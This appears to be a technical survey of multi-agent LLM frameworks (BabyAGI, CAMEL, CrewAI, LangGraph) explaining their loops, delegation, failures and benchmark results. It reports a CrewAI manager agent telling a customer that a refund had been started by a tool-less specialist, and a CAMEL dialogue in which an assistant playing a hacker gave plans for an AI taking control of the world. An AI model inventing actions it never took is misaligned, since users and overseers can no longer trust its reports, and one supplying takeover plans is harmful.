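BabyCatAGI was less flexible than the original BabyAGI because it had no task creation step in which to revise the plan if the first search showed that it rested on a wrong assumption. The original could change its plan, but it did not give the model the earlier results, as BabyCatAGI did. A design that did both would need to record dependencies and revise them when a result made the old plan unsuitable.

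Nakajima's main script also gained options that did not change the basic loop. In the May 2023 code in hskimim's walk-through, one setting let a person type the replies in place of the model. Another let several running copies of the program share one task list, which only the main copy reordered. With that setting, BabyAGI no longer had to work through tasks one at a time, though it still did so by default.

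### A new project under the old name

In September 2024 the original project moved to a separate archive, and a different program took over the name. According to the new README, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the 2023 script introduced "task planning as a method for developing autonomous agents". That is generous, since ReAct's thoughts had already split questions into steps. BabyAGI's more specific contribution was to keep the plan as data that software could store, display and reorder.

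The newer BabyAGI is an experimental framework for an agent that builds itself. Its core is a database that stores functions, small pieces of code for particular jobs, and records which functions depend on others. When asked to fetch a sports score and email it to someone, for example, the agent first checks whether an existing function will do. If not, it breaks the job into smaller functions, writes the code for them and stores them for later use. Nakajima explains that attempts to expand the earlier BabyAGI led to this approach, and warns that the framework is not meant for production use.

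The "babyagi" package on the Python Package Index now installs this version too, as PyPI's *BabyAGI* documents. The 2023 task loop is in a repository called "babyagi_archive".

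## What did CAMEL gain by having two models play roles?

CAMEL replaced the person in a chat with a second language model. One model gave instructions and the other carried them out, so the plan developed one instruction at a time as they talked. Li and colleagues wanted both to complete tasks and to study how models cooperate, and they published the conversations as datasets.

### From an idea to a conversation

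A person supplied a rough idea and two roles. In the paper's main example, the idea was to develop a trading bot for the stock market, and the roles were a stock trader and a Python programmer. A session then went like this:

1. A model acting as the "task specifier" rewrote the idea as a concrete task. The bot would now look for positive and negative comments about a particular stock on social media and trade on the results.
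2. The software gave two copies of GPT-3.5 a system prompt each, containing both roles and the task. The stock trader became the "AI user" and the programmer became the "AI assistant".
3. The AI user wrote one instruction.
4. The AI assistant replied with a solution.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeated until the AI user declared the task complete or the software ended the conversation.

The task specifier helped people who knew too little about a field to write a detailed request. It also added details they had not asked for, such as having the bot read social media, and the set-up had no step in which they approved the new version.

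Formally, let Mₜ be the set of all instructions and solutions up to time t. The AI user U and the assistant A produce the next instruction I and solution S as follows:

Iₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ)

Sₜ₊₁ = A(Mₜ, Iₜ₊₁)

The software then adds the new pair to the record, so both models work from the whole conversation, whereas BabyAGI's execution prompt listed only the names of earlier tasks. However, every call sends the conversation again. If each message is k tokens long, n messages require about kn(n − 1)/2 tokens of repeated text. With 100-token messages, that is 19,000 tokens for 20 messages and 78,000 for 40. Li and colleagues capped conversations at 40 messages largely because of this quadratic growth.

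### The inception prompts

Li and colleagues called their method inception prompting. People write prompts only before the conversation starts, and from then on the two models prompt each other. The system prompts for the two agents mostly mirror each other, and they have six main parts:

- **Roles.** Each prompt opens with both roles and an instruction never to swap them. The assistant's version adds that it must never instruct the AI user.
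- **Task.** Both prompts include the specified task and a statement that the two agents share an interest in completing it.
- **Turns.** The AI user must give one instruction at a time and must not ask questions.
- **Format.** The AI user writes an instruction and then an input, which contains any further information or the word "None". The assistant starts with "Solution:", gives a specific answer with examples, and ends with "Next request."
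- **Refusal.** The assistant must decline an instruction that it cannot carry out for physical, moral or legal reasons, or for lack of ability, and explain why.
- **Completion.** The AI user continues until it believes the assistant has solved the task. It then replies with nothing but a completion token, a fixed word that the software recognizes.

The instruction-and-input format also served to make the conversations reusable as training data, because it matches the usual layout of data for teaching models to follow instructions.

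Models do not always follow their prompts, so the software had its own stopping rules. It ended the conversation when the completion token appeared, when the assistant issued an instruction, or when the AI user went three rounds without giving one. It also stopped if either agent reached its context limit or the conversation reached 40 messages.

### A trading bot that would not run

The published trading-bot conversation had 14 instructions. The AI user first asked for the necessary Python libraries, and the assistant listed them with the commands to install them. The second instruction was to import them, and the assistant wrote the code. The third was to set up access to Twitter. Its input field named the required credentials but did not contain them, so the assistant wrote code with placeholders.

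The AI user then asked for a function to judge whether a tweet was positive, neutral or negative. Next it asked for the average over many tweets, and the assistant wrote a function that called the previous one. Because they shared a history, the AI user didn't have to explain what already existed. Finally, it asked for a function that would monitor social media and trade continuously. After receiving it, the AI user sent the completion token.

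The finished program would have crashed the first time it tried to decide on a trade, because the assistant had given two functions the same name. In reply to the ninth instruction, it wrote a function called "execute_trade", which took three inputs and decided whether to buy or sell. Two instructions later, it used that name for a function that placed the order and needed seven inputs. In Python, the later definition replaces the earlier one, but the final function still calls "execute_trade" with three inputs.

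Running the code once would have exposed the mistake, but neither agent could run it. The AI user judged the task complete from the text alone. Li and colleagues separately demonstrated an agent that could run code and generate images, but the agents in their main experiments had no tools.

### Four ways the conversations failed

Li and colleagues identified four recurring failures, and most of the prompt's stranger clauses are there to prevent them.

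| Failure | Published example | Rule against it |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped roles | An assistant reviewing translations began giving instructions, and the AI user tried to follow them | Fixed roles in the prompt; the software stops if the assistant gives an instruction |
| Repeated instructions | Asked to design an exercise for actors, the assistant sent the request back unchanged | No clause names this; the closest is the demand for a specific solution |
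| Empty promises | The assistant promised to write a script and did not write one | The "Solution:" format, with implementations and examples |
| Endless exchanges | The agents kept saying goodbye to each other | The completion token, with the 40-message limit as a backstop |

In the last example, the assistant remarked that the two seemed to be stuck in a loop, but the goodbyes continued because it had no way to end the program. Without a limit, a conversation like this could run to thousands of calls and cost hundreds of dollars.

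The rules reduced these failures but did not eliminate them. In the general-purpose dataset, AI Society, conversations most often ended because the assistant gave an instruction, which the software treated as a swap of roles. In the programming dataset, the most common cause was the token limit, since replies containing code are long. The completion token was not the most common ending in either dataset.

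Fixing one failure could also make another worse. Li and colleagues tried removing the assistant's fixed reply format and, separately, having a model plan the subtasks in advance. Both changes led to more conversations ending with the completion token and fewer ending in swapped roles, but also to more empty promises.

Some conversations lost track of the task because the agents lacked tools. An AI user might ask the assistant to book a meeting, for example, and the assistant would ask for access to the calendar. The AI user would reply that, as a language model, it had no access to one, and the agents would drop the original instruction. The refusal clause did not always prevent harmful answers. In a dialogue that Li and colleagues published as a warning, an assistant playing a hacker supplied plans for an AI that wanted to take control of the world.

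In its documentation, CAMEL-AI, the organization behind the project, still advises users to monitor role-playing sessions for infinite loops.

### The optional critic

A developer could add a third agent, the critic. At each turn, the AI user or the assistant would then write several possible messages, and the critic would choose which one the conversation continued from.

In the published example, a postdoctoral researcher and a PhD student write a research proposal on the ethics of language models, with a professor as critic. The AI user offers three ways to begin. The critic picks the one that starts with a review of earlier research, saying that one alternative lacks structure and the other is too narrow.

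CAMEL-AI describes this as a heuristic tree search, in which the agents propose branches and the critic selects among them. It was inspired by Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to estimate the value of a move, typically by simulating what might follow. CAMEL's critic instead judges the messages as written, and its prompt requires it to choose one even if all of them are bad.

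A person can also act as the critic, in which case the choice is external feedback. The main evaluation used conversations between two agents, so it doesn't show how much a critic would help.

### Delegation between equals

LangChain considered CAMEL novel because its two agents worked as equals. LangChain's own earlier designs used what it called "stacking", in which one agent called another as a tool. The second agent returned a result and had no further part in the work. AutoGPT's sub-agents worked in much the same way.

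CAMEL's software alternates between the two models, so neither calls the other, and it gives each the task and the full conversation. Delegation is therefore a continuing exchange in which the AI user can adapt its next instruction to the last solution, and the assistant can explain that an instruction is impossible. The agents don't have equal authority, though, because only the AI user can give instructions and declare the task complete.

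The arrangement had two weaknesses as a model of teamwork. Both agents were GPT-3.5, so the "stock trader" had no knowledge of trading that the "programmer" lacked. A role prompt can affect which parts of its training a model draws on, but it can't add knowledge. The assistant was also supposed to avoid asking questions, because Li and colleagues found that questions contributed to swapped roles. A human programmer would want to ask a trader which stock to follow and how much money to risk.

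LangChain suggested giving each agent different tools, so that one might handle code and the other a project-management system. The agents would then differ in what they could do as well as in their prompts. CrewAI later made roles and tools part of every agent's definition.

### Did the conversations produce better answers?

For their evaluation, Li and colleagues drew 100 tasks from AI Society and 100 from the programming dataset. GPT-4 condensed each conversation into a final solution, which they compared with a single answer from GPT-3.5. People judged only the AI Society tasks, casting 453 votes without knowing which method had produced which answer. GPT-4 judged both sets of tasks and two further comparisons.

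| CAMEL compared with | Judge | CAMEL preferred | Other preferred | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer, AI Society | People | 76.3% | 10.4% | 13.3% |
| Single answer, AI Society | GPT-4 | 73.0% | 23.0% | 4.0% |
| Single answer, programming | GPT-4 | 76.0% | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Single answer with step-by-step reasoning | GPT-4 | 68.0% | 28.0% | 4.0% |
| Two agents with shortened prompts | GPT-4 | 75.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |

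The margins are large, and people and GPT-4 agreed. But the judges were choosing the answer they liked better, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer longer answers. One sample task was to create a tool that analyzes film footage and suggests where to cut it. CAMEL's answer included scripts for splitting a video into frames, putting it back together and tracking faces, followed by advice to develop the scripts further so that they could suggest cuts. The single model's answer was a list of six general steps.

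A filmmaker could reasonably prefer the scripts, although neither answer provides the tool. Preference judgements can show that an answer is clearer, more detailed or a better starting point, but not that the code runs or the task is finished. The trading bot answer, for example, looks complete but is unfinished.

The comparison also favored CAMEL in ways that have little to do with roles. GPT-4, the stronger model, rewrote CAMEL's solutions before the judging. CAMEL could also use dozens of calls per task, while the baseline had only one, although step-by-step reasoning made its answer stronger. A fairer test would give a single model the same number of calls to work through the task.

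The shortened prompts come closest to isolating the effect of roles. They kept the two agents, their roles and the completion token, but dropped the rules on turns, reply format and refusals. GPT-4 preferred the original version in three cases out of four. So the gain probably owed a lot to requiring one concrete instruction followed by one concrete solution, and having two characters talk was not enough to produce it.

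### The conversations as training data

Li and colleagues also used CAMEL to produce large datasets. For AI Society, a model generated 50 roles for the assistant, 50 for the AI user and ten tasks for each pair, which makes 25,000 conversations. The programming dataset combined 20 programming languages with 50 fields of work. For the mathematics and science datasets, GPT-4 wrote and answered 50,000 problems in mathematics and 60,000 in physics, chemistry and biology, without role-playing.

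They then trained LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, on all four datasets and tested it on HumanEval, a benchmark that checks programs by running them. The trained model solved 14.0% of the problems on the first attempt, up from 10.5% before training. When allowed 100 attempts per problem, it solved 57.9%, up from 36.5%. GPT-3.5 solved 69.4% on the first attempt.

HumanEval is a stricter test than a vote, but it measured the newly trained model rather than the two-agent team. The training data also included the mathematics and science problems, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the role-playing conversations.

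### Workforce: from a pair to a team

A conversation between two agents becomes unwieldy when a task needs several kinds of work. In November 2024, CAMEL-AI's *We have added the Workforce module* (2024) announced a system for larger teams. Workforce uses a hierarchy instead of a dialogue. A planner splits the task, a coordinator assigns each part based on the workers' descriptions and tools, and the workers carry out the parts.

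*OWL* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of this kind that was given a compressed folder and asked how many applicants for the job in the enclosed PDF lacked exactly one qualification. The planner wrote four subtasks. A document worker unpacked the folder, found the job advertisement and a spreadsheet, and listed seven required qualifications. A coding worker then wrote and ran a program to check all 50 applicants, and found 17 who lacked exactly one.

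Each worker received its subtask, the original question and the results of the subtasks it depended on, but not the details of the other workers' tool calls. This is a compromise between CAMEL's original design, in which every call included the whole conversation, and BabyAGI's, in which the worker got almost nothing. It keeps prompts short and still passes the seven qualifications to the worker that needs them.

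Workforce can also change its plan. If a worker reports failure, the planner receives the reason and writes a new set of subtasks, by default up to two times. According to the current documentation, CAMEL-AI's *Workforce*, workers can also run in parallel, and the software can retry a failed task or split it further. Agents can be given a tool for asking a person questions, which AutoGPT's agent lacked. The original pair remains as one type of worker, for jobs such as brainstorming and debate.

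### Results on questions with known answers

Hu and colleagues tested Workforce on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and other tools. An answer counts only if it exactly matches the known one, according to Princeton's *Benchmark*. All the systems compared had the same tools.

| System | Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | GPT-4o | 37.58% |
| Role-playing pair | GPT-4o | 54.55% |
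| Role-playing pair | GPT-4o, with o3-mini for reasoning and code | 58.18% |
| Workforce | GPT-4o, with o3-mini for reasoning and code | 60.61% |
| Workforce | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.70% |

The role-playing pair's 17-point lead over the single agent is much better evidence for CAMEL's original idea than the preference votes were, because it is based on correct answers and both systems used GPT-4o. The comparison still doesn't separate the effect of a second agent from the effect of more model calls.

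The case for the larger team is weaker. Workforce with GPT-4o beat the comparable pair by 2.4 points, or four of the 165 questions. Hu and colleagues also gave it three attempts at each question, which was an advantage unless the pair had three as well. Workforce scored about 43% without replanning, less than the pair, and about 60% with two rounds of replanning. But each worker assesses whether it has failed, so a wrong answer that it marks as successful does not trigger a new plan.

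In one such case, the question was how many metro stations a traveler was from their destination. The planner turned this into a subtask about how many stations lay between the traveler and the destination. The worker correctly counted seven, but the answer to the original question was eight. Planner errors like this accounted for 21% of the failures with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tool limitations accounted for 33%.

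OWL (Optimized Workforce Learning) trains the planner. Hu and colleagues first trained the open model Qwen2.5-32B on 1,599 successful runs, then on pairs of better and worse runs. With GPT-4o as the workers, the score rose from 36.36% to 52.73%. In a separate comparison, training only the planner gave 45.45% and training only the workers gave 31.51%, so dividing the task better mattered more than carrying out the parts better.

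Workforce's 69.70% was the best result for an open-source system in Hu and colleagues' comparison in May 2025, but newer systems have scored higher. Steel.dev, which compiles results for AI agents, lists two at over 86%. In June 2026 the company CustomGPT.ai reported 93.36% in *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026), using GAIA's private test questions rather than the public validation set used for Workforce. The models also improved a great deal over that year, so the gap is a poor measure of Workforce's design.

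## How does CrewAI divide and delegate work?

A developer using CrewAI decides on the roles and tasks before the run begins. The team of agents, called a crew, normally works through a list of tasks, and each agent passes on only its finished output, whereas CAMEL's two agents worked out each step in conversation. Alternatively, a manager agent can assign the work, or the developer can use Flows, a later layer in which ordinary code determines what runs next.

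### From fields to prompts

CrewAI requires every agent to have a role (such as "Research Analyst"), a goal, and a backstory that gives the model context and a personality. The developer can also choose a model and tools for each agent. By default, an agent has 20 iterations to finish a task and must then give its best answer, so it can't run forever the way AutoGPT could in continuous mode.

A task needs a description and an expected output, which explains what the finished work should look like. CrewAI's *Tasks* also lists optional fields, including the agent responsible and the context, meaning the earlier tasks whose outputs the agent will receive. A crew combines agents and tasks with a process, either sequential or hierarchical. The last task's output becomes the crew's output.

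The software turns these fields into a prompt. A developer posted part of one in *Does hierarchical process even work?*, a thread on CrewAI's forum. The prompt begins with "You are" and the agent's role, followed by the backstory, the words "Your personal goal is:" and the goal. A list of tools comes next. An agent with tools also gets instructions to write a thought, an action and the action's input, which is the ReAct format. The rest of the prompt is the task's description, its expected output and any earlier outputs.

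CrewAI's *Customizing Prompts* warns that the software adds instructions developers may not know about. For example, an agent without tools gets the line "I MUST use these formats, my job depends on it!" Developers can print the complete prompt and replace the standard wording with their own.

Like CAMEL's role prompts, a backstory can't add to what the model learned in training. CrewAI advises developers to spend most of their time on task instructions, because most failures occur there.

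### A report written in sequence

CrewAI's *Collaboration* includes an example with a researcher, a writer and an editor. The researcher looks into recent developments in quantum computing and summarizes the key findings, with sources. The writer turns the summary into an 800-word article, and the editor prepares it for publication.

At the first handover, the writer receives the research summary. The writer doesn't see the pages the researcher found, the searches that failed or the reasons for choosing one source over another unless the researcher included them in the summary. Some details may be lost even earlier, because if the researcher's history grows too long for the context window, the software by default summarizes it and continues. CrewAI recommends turning this off for legal or medical work, so that the run stops with an error when the history is too long.

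At the second handover, the editor receives only the draft, because the editing task lists only the writing task as its context. Suppose the summary describes a quantum computer with 100 qubits and the writer changes the number to 1,000. The editor can improve the sentence but cannot tell that the number is wrong.

The developer could fix this by adding the research task to the editor's context, so that the editor has both numbers. But if the researcher had misread a web page, the summary and the draft would contain the same wrong number, and the editor would need a search tool to find the mistake.

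A known drawback of the sequential process is that the initial context slowly fades as agents pass tasks along. The lecturer in *multi agent collaboration*, a DeepLearning.AI lesson on CrewAI, describes this loss and considers it acceptable for some jobs.

In CrewAI's *sequential process*, tasks run in a "linear progression", though developers can make parts of it parallel. For example, they can mark two research tasks as asynchronous, so that one collects ideas for an article while the other covers the subject's history. The writing task uses both as context and waits for them to finish.

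### How an agent asks a colleague for help

An agent can also involve a colleague in the middle of a task. If the developer turns on delegation for that agent, the software adds two tools:

- **Delegate work to coworker** takes a task, some context and the coworker's name.
- **Ask question to coworker** takes a question, some context and the coworker's name.

The coworker does the job, and the agent that asked receives the answer as the result of a tool call. In an early copy of the code on Hugging Face, the tools for delegating work and asking questions both pass their input to the same function, so they differ mostly in the description that the model reads.

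Like AutoGPT's sub-agents, the coworker depends on what the calling agent writes for it. The calling agent must also decide that it needs help. In another of CrewAI's examples, a writer agent gets a single task, with instructions to write an article on AI in healthcare and collaborate with teammates. The writer can consult the researcher and the editor, but no rule requires it to consult either.

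Delegation is now off by default. CrewAI's *Hierarchical Process* says this gives users explicit control. Delegation can cause loops in which two agents keep handing a job back and forth, so CrewAI suggests letting a coordinator delegate and turning the setting off for specialists. The company also claims that agents with memory delegate better over time, but it offers no measurements.

### The same report with a manager

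In the hierarchical process, a manager agent directs the others. The developer can either define the manager or name a model and let the software create a standard manager. The manager plans, assigns tasks, reviews results and judges whether the work is complete, according to CrewAI's *Processes*.

Suppose the developer replaces the three tasks with one, to produce a publishable article on quantum computing. One contributor to the forum thread traced how the code handles delegation, and on that account the run would go like this:

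1. The software gives the manager the task and the two delegation tools, whose descriptions list the available workers.
2. The manager calls the delegation tool, names the researcher, and writes a task and some context.
3. The software creates a temporary task. The researcher carries it out, and the summary returns to the manager.
4. The manager delegates the writing, receives the draft, and delegates the editing.
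5. The manager gives its final answer.

The manager sees both the summary and the draft, so it could notice that 100 qubits had become 1,000 and send the draft back. The lecturer in the DeepLearning.AI lesson says the main attraction is that one agent always remembers the original goal and can ask for improvements.

The handovers are less reliable, however. In the sequential process, the software copies one agent's output into the next agent's prompt, but here the manager has to write out anything it passes to a worker. To pass on an 800-word draft in full, it must reproduce about 1,000 tokens, and it may shorten or alter the text. If it asks the editor to polish the article without including the text, the editor won't have the draft to work from.

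A manager also adds model calls. Three agents working in sequence need at least three calls, not counting searches. With a manager, the same job needs at least seven: three by the workers, three for the manager to delegate, and one for the final answer.

### When the manager does not manage

*Why CrewAI’s Manager-Worker Architecture Fails* tested a customer-support crew running on GPT-4o. A triage agent labeled each question as technical, billing or both, and two specialists answered the questions. The first question was why a laptop was overheating.

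With CrewAI's standard manager, the triage agent correctly labeled a question about an overheating laptop as technical, and the technical specialist answered it well. The manager then sent the question to the billing specialist anyway, and the crew's final answer was about a possible mismatch between the overheating laptop and a billing complaint. When a customer asked about both overheating and a double charge, the final answer covered only the charge.

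The developer had listed three tasks: triage, technical support and billing. The manager ran all three in order, and the last output became the crew's answer. CrewAI mentions that tasks still follow an order in the hierarchical process, but a developer who has read that the manager coordinates the work would reasonably expect it to skip an irrelevant task.

A custom manager fixed the routing. Its backstory specified what to do for each label, with "ELSE" between the branches. For the laptop question, the manager now stopped after the technical answer, using about 10,000 tokens and 24 seconds. It gave a combined reply to the question about both problems, using about 20,000 tokens. A generic manager prompt like the one in CrewAI's documentation produced the same errors as the standard manager.

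The combined reply had a more serious fault, which the test's evaluation missed. It told the customer that the billing specialist had examined the account, found two identical charges and started a refund. The published code gives that specialist no tools, so it could not have done any of this. The manager followed its routing instructions but still passed on the invented refund. The test covers too few questions to establish a failure rate, but the fault in the standard manager matches other developers' reports.

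In the forum thread, one developer's custom manager received a prompt with an unfilled placeholder where the user's request should have been. When the developer switched to the standard manager, that manager received the content planner's task and tools and tried to do the work itself. Another developer typed "hello" to a crew with a math task, and the manager asked for the details of the calculation.

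Some manager agents' attempts to delegate failed. One user reported that a manager's tool calls repeatedly caused errors because they had the wrong format. The manager treated the errors as a wording problem and wrote, "I will now simplify the descriptions even further", which could not fix the format. The same user still found the hierarchical process useful because the manager turned one worker's answers into questions for another. A contributor later found version 0.114.0 much better.

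A forum thread titled *Hierarchical Process* describes a different fault in a crew much like the one in the report example. A project manager was supposed to delegate to a writer and then to a reviewer. It correctly named the writer, but the delegation tool rejected the name and listed the project manager as the only valid coworker. The run looped until it timed out. A reply said the software had built the tool before it had the list of workers, and pointed to GitHub issue 4783, which has a reproduction and a proposed patch. The developer had also assigned the task to the project manager, which may have contributed, since that was the only name the tool accepted. A stronger model would not have helped, because the model had already chosen the right coworker.

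CrewAI's documentation makes such mistakes easier. The hierarchical example in *Collaboration* lists a project manager among the ordinary agents and also sets a model for the manager. According to CrewAI's description of that setting, the software would then create a second manager. The forum contributor who traced the code advised developers to keep the manager out of that list.

### When a late task exposes an early error

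Suppose the editor does find a source in the quantum computing article that looks wrong. In the sequential process, the research task is already finished, and the task list has no rule for returning to it. If the editor has permission to delegate, it can delegate a recheck to the researcher and use the result in its own version. In the hierarchical process, the manager can send the work back. In both cases, the recheck happens only if the model requests it.

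A developer described a failure of this kind in *Agent Delegation Issue*. The crew used GPT-4o mini to collect facts about plant species. One agent found web pages, a second extracted data from them and a third wrote a summary. When the second agent found missing fields, it was supposed to delegate back to the first for more pages. Instead, the crew went straight to the summary, although the developer had enabled delegation for the agents.

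CrewAI has automatic checks, called guardrails, that can stop a bad output before it reaches the next task. A guardrail can be a function written by the developer. In one of CrewAI's examples, the function rejects blog posts over 200 words. CrewAI sends the error message back to the agent, which tries again, by default up to three times.

The developer can also write the rule in plain English and have the agent's own model check the output against it. One sample rule requires a research report to cite at least five credible sources and avoid unverified claims. This kind of check is mostly self-critique, whereas a function that opened each link to confirm the page exists would add external feedback.

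Both kinds of guardrail are limited in the report example because they return failed work to the agent that just did it. If the edited article fails because the research was poor, the editor gets three more attempts with the same research. A guardrail therefore works best on the task where the error begins. The guardrail function also receives only the output under review, so a developer who wants to compare the article with the research summary has to supply the summary separately.

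The developer can also require a person to review an agent's final answer at the same points, though this is off by default. Reviewing the research summary can catch a bad source before the writer uses it. If the person sees only the edited article, they may still catch the problem, but only after two more agents have built on it.

### Flows: moving the decisions into code

CrewAI's *Flows* describes how to build workflows from ordinary functions. The developer marks one or more functions as starting points and others to run when a particular function finishes. In the introductory example, one function has a model name a random city. When it finishes, a second function has the model write a fun fact about that city. A function in a Flow can call a model directly, run a single agent or start a whole crew.

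The functions in a Flow share a state, a record that each of them can read and update. CrewAI can save this state to a database so that a run can resume after a restart. Flows also support branches and loops. Functions called routers select the next branch and can send a failed step back for another try. A Manning book has a section on this technique in its chapter on Flows.

A Flow for the report could store the research summary, the draft and a count of attempts in its state. After the writer finishes, a function extracts the numbers from the draft and looks for each one in the summary. A router sends the draft back to the writer if a number is missing from the summary, and sends the job back to the researcher if the summary lacks sources. After two failed attempts, the code stops and prompts a person for input. The developer puts both the summary and the draft into the editor's prompt.

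The customer-support test shows why a role-based framework needed Flows. The custom manager's backstory set out routing rules in English, which worked only as long as the model followed them. In a Flow, the triage agent would still use a model to label the question, but one line of code could skip the billing specialist whenever the label was "technical". In another forum thread, *Manager agent delegates task to wrong agent in a hierarchical process*, a contributor took this approach by adding a step that determines which agents take part.

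The disadvantage of a Flow is that the developer has to foresee the paths. A manager can respond to an unexpected finding by creating a new task, while a Flow can take only the routes its code allows. The two can be combined, with a Flow controlling the main sequence and a crew handling one open-ended step. CrewAI now recommends roughly this arrangement, with the Flow also controlling the state and crews used only for steps that benefit from several agents working together.

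CrewAI markets Flows to LangGraph users as a way to get the same conditional routing and shared state with less code. By September 2026, the framework was in its 1.15 series. New projects now define agents and tasks in configuration files by default, with the older Python layout as an option. The sequential and hierarchical processes remain. In 2024, CrewAI also planned a "consensual" process, in which agents would make decisions together, but the current documentation no longer mentions it.

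## Why was LangGraph built around cycles and shared state?

LangGraph represents an agent as a graph. The nodes are steps, and the edges are arrows that determine which step can follow which. An edge can lead back to an earlier node, forming a cycle. LangChain wanted cycles because its existing toolkit had no easy way to build them. All the nodes share a state, like the functions in a CrewAI Flow. The software saves this state between steps so that a run can stop and continue later.

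### What chains and the ready-made loop could not do

Developers used LangChain's toolkit to build chains, which are fixed sequences of steps, such as fetching documents and then writing an answer. When LangGraph launched, LangChain explained that these chains were effectively directed acyclic graphs, in which no path leads back to a step that has already run. An agent loop needs a path back because it repeats earlier steps.

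LangChain offered a ready-made loop called AgentExecutor, but developers kept asking for changes to it. Some wanted a person to approve each tool call, and others wanted to control how the agent handled a long list of past steps. LangChain therefore rebuilt the loop in LangGraph, with one node that calls the model and one that runs tools. A conditional edge leads from the model either to the tools or to the end of the run, and a fixed edge leads from the tools back to the model. To add an approval step, the developer puts another node between the model and the tools.

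A programmer can write an agent's loop without a graph, as an ordinary "while" loop in a single function. Campos rejected that design because the software could not save the run partway through and resume it on another machine. If an agent fails nine minutes into a ten-minute job, starting again wastes those nine minutes and all the model calls made in them. Dividing the loop into separate steps lets the software save the run between steps.

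LangChain also looked at existing software for running multi-step jobs. Apache Airflow and similar schedulers could not handle cycles. Temporal and similar systems, which preserve a program's progress through crashes, came closer, but they could not stream partial output to a user, added a delay between steps, and slowed down as a run's history grew.

### State, nodes and edges

The developer defines the state as a set of named fields. A node is a function that reads the state and returns new values for the fields it changes. It may call a model or run only ordinary code. A fixed edge always leads to the same node, while a conditional edge calls a function that picks the next node based on the current state.

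Each field has a rule, called a reducer, for combining its current value s with an update u:

s′ = r(s, u)

By default r(s, u) = u, so the update replaces the old value. For a list, the developer can choose r(s, u) = s + u, which adds the new items to the end. If the state contains a draft that uses the default rule and a list of comments that uses the appending rule, a node that returns a new draft and one comment replaces the old draft and adds the comment to the earlier ones.

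LangGraph runs the graph in rounds, which LangChain calls super-steps. The design comes from Pregel, a Google system. Each round has three stages:

1. The software finds the nodes that have new input.
2. It gives each of them a separate copy of the state and runs them in parallel.
3. When all of them have finished, it merges their updates into the shared state.

The run ends when no node has new input or when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

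Nodes that run in the same round do not receive each other's updates. In one of LangChain's examples, node A leads to both B and C, which lead to D, and each node adds its own letter to a list. B and C both receive a list containing only the letter A, and D then receives all three letters. If one branch has more steps than the other, the developer can set D to run only after all pending work is finished.

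If B and C both update a field that uses the default rule, LangGraph cannot determine which value to keep and stops with an error, as LangChain's *INVALID_CONCURRENT_GRAPH_UPDATE* explains. The developer has to supply a rule that combines the two values.

LangChain has given conflicting accounts of how LangGraph orders simultaneous updates when it merges them. According to Campos, the order does not depend on which node finishes first. An older LangChain guide warns that the order may not be consistent and recommends storing each result with a value to sort by, which is safer when order matters.

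### A writer, a test and up to three returns

Suppose a developer wants a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. A writer node has a model write the function, and a test node runs it on 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400, so 2000 and 2024 are leap years, and 1900 and 2023 are not.

The state has four fields: the draft, the number of attempts, whether the latest draft has passed, and a list of failed tests. New failures go on the end of the list, and the other fields follow the default rule.

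A fixed edge leads from the writer to the test. After the test, a conditional edge applies this rule:

- If the draft passed, end the run.
- If it failed and there have been fewer than four attempts, return to the writer.
- If the fourth attempt failed, leave the loop.

The writer can therefore get its work back three times. The table shows the shared state after each round of a possible run.

| Round | Node | Draft: a leap year is... | Attempts | Passed | Failed tests | Next |
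|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | Empty | 0 | No | None | Writer |
| 1 | Writer | Divisible by 4 | 1 | No | None | Test |
| 2 | Test | Divisible by 4 | 1 | No | 1900 | Writer |
| 3 | Writer | Divisible by 4 but not by 100 | 2 | No | 1900 | Test |
| 4 | Test | Divisible by 4 but not by 100 | 2 | No | 1900, 2000 | Writer |
| 5 | Writer | As above, but also if divisible by 400 | 3 | No | 1900, 2000 | Test |
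| 6 | Test | As above, but also if divisible by 400 | 3 | Yes | 1900, 2000 | End |

The run takes six rounds and three model calls. The conditional edge does not need a round of its own.

The rule for the list of failures matters in round 5, when the writer receives both failed tests. Under the default rule, the failure for 2000 would have replaced the one for 1900. The model could then have fixed 2000 by going back to the first draft, which gets 2000 right and 1900 wrong. The loop might have alternated between the two drafts until it ran out of attempts.

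In that case the fourth attempt would fail in round 8. The state would then contain four attempts, a "No" in the passed field and a draft that is wrong about 2000. The conditional edge would lead out of the loop to wherever the developer chose. The run could end and return the draft, but the user would also need to see the passed field, because the code looks finished. Or the edge could lead to a node that asks a person for help.

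LangGraph also has its own limit on rounds and raises an error if a run exceeds it. LangChain shows how to catch this error. The default limit has been 10,007 rounds since version 1.1.4. Each draft in this example takes two rounds, so without the attempt counter the loop could produce about 5,000 drafts before the error. LangChain's *GRAPH RECURSION LIMIT* says that the error often comes from an infinite loop, although a complex graph can reach the limit without one. The built-in limit is a last resort, and a developer who cares about cost should set a much lower one.

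A separate setting, the retry policy, handles technical faults. If the model provider's server returns an error, the policy can run the writer node again. A wrong answer for 1900 doesn't raise an error, so only the conditional edge can send it back to that node.

### Saved checkpoints

LangGraph saves a snapshot of the state after every round, using a component called a checkpointer. For a graph with two nodes in sequence, LangChain's *Checkpointers* prints a full history of four snapshots: an empty one, one with the user's input, and one after each node. Each snapshot also records which node comes next. By the same count, the six-round leap-year run would produce eight snapshots.

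If the program crashes during the last test, it can resume from the snapshot taken after round 5 and test the third draft without writing it again. When several nodes run in parallel and one fails, LangGraph keeps the results of those that finished, so only the failed node has to run again.

But a node that stops halfway restarts from its first line, so if it had already sent an email, it will send another. LangChain advises developers to write nodes that can safely run twice, for example by checking whether the email has already gone out.

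Developers can also return to an old snapshot, such as the one after round 2, edit the state and continue from there, leaving the original history intact. LangGraph makes the later model calls again, so the new run may turn out differently even if the developer changes nothing.

Snapshots belong to a thread, which is a series of runs that share saved state. This lets a chatbot remember a conversation, but it can cause problems in a loop. If the user requests a second function in the same thread, the attempt counter is still at 3 and the list still contains the leap-year failures, so the writer would get only one attempt. The developer has to reset both fields. Returning an empty list doesn't clear the failures, because it is added to the old list instead of replacing it. LangGraph has an "Overwrite" instruction for this.

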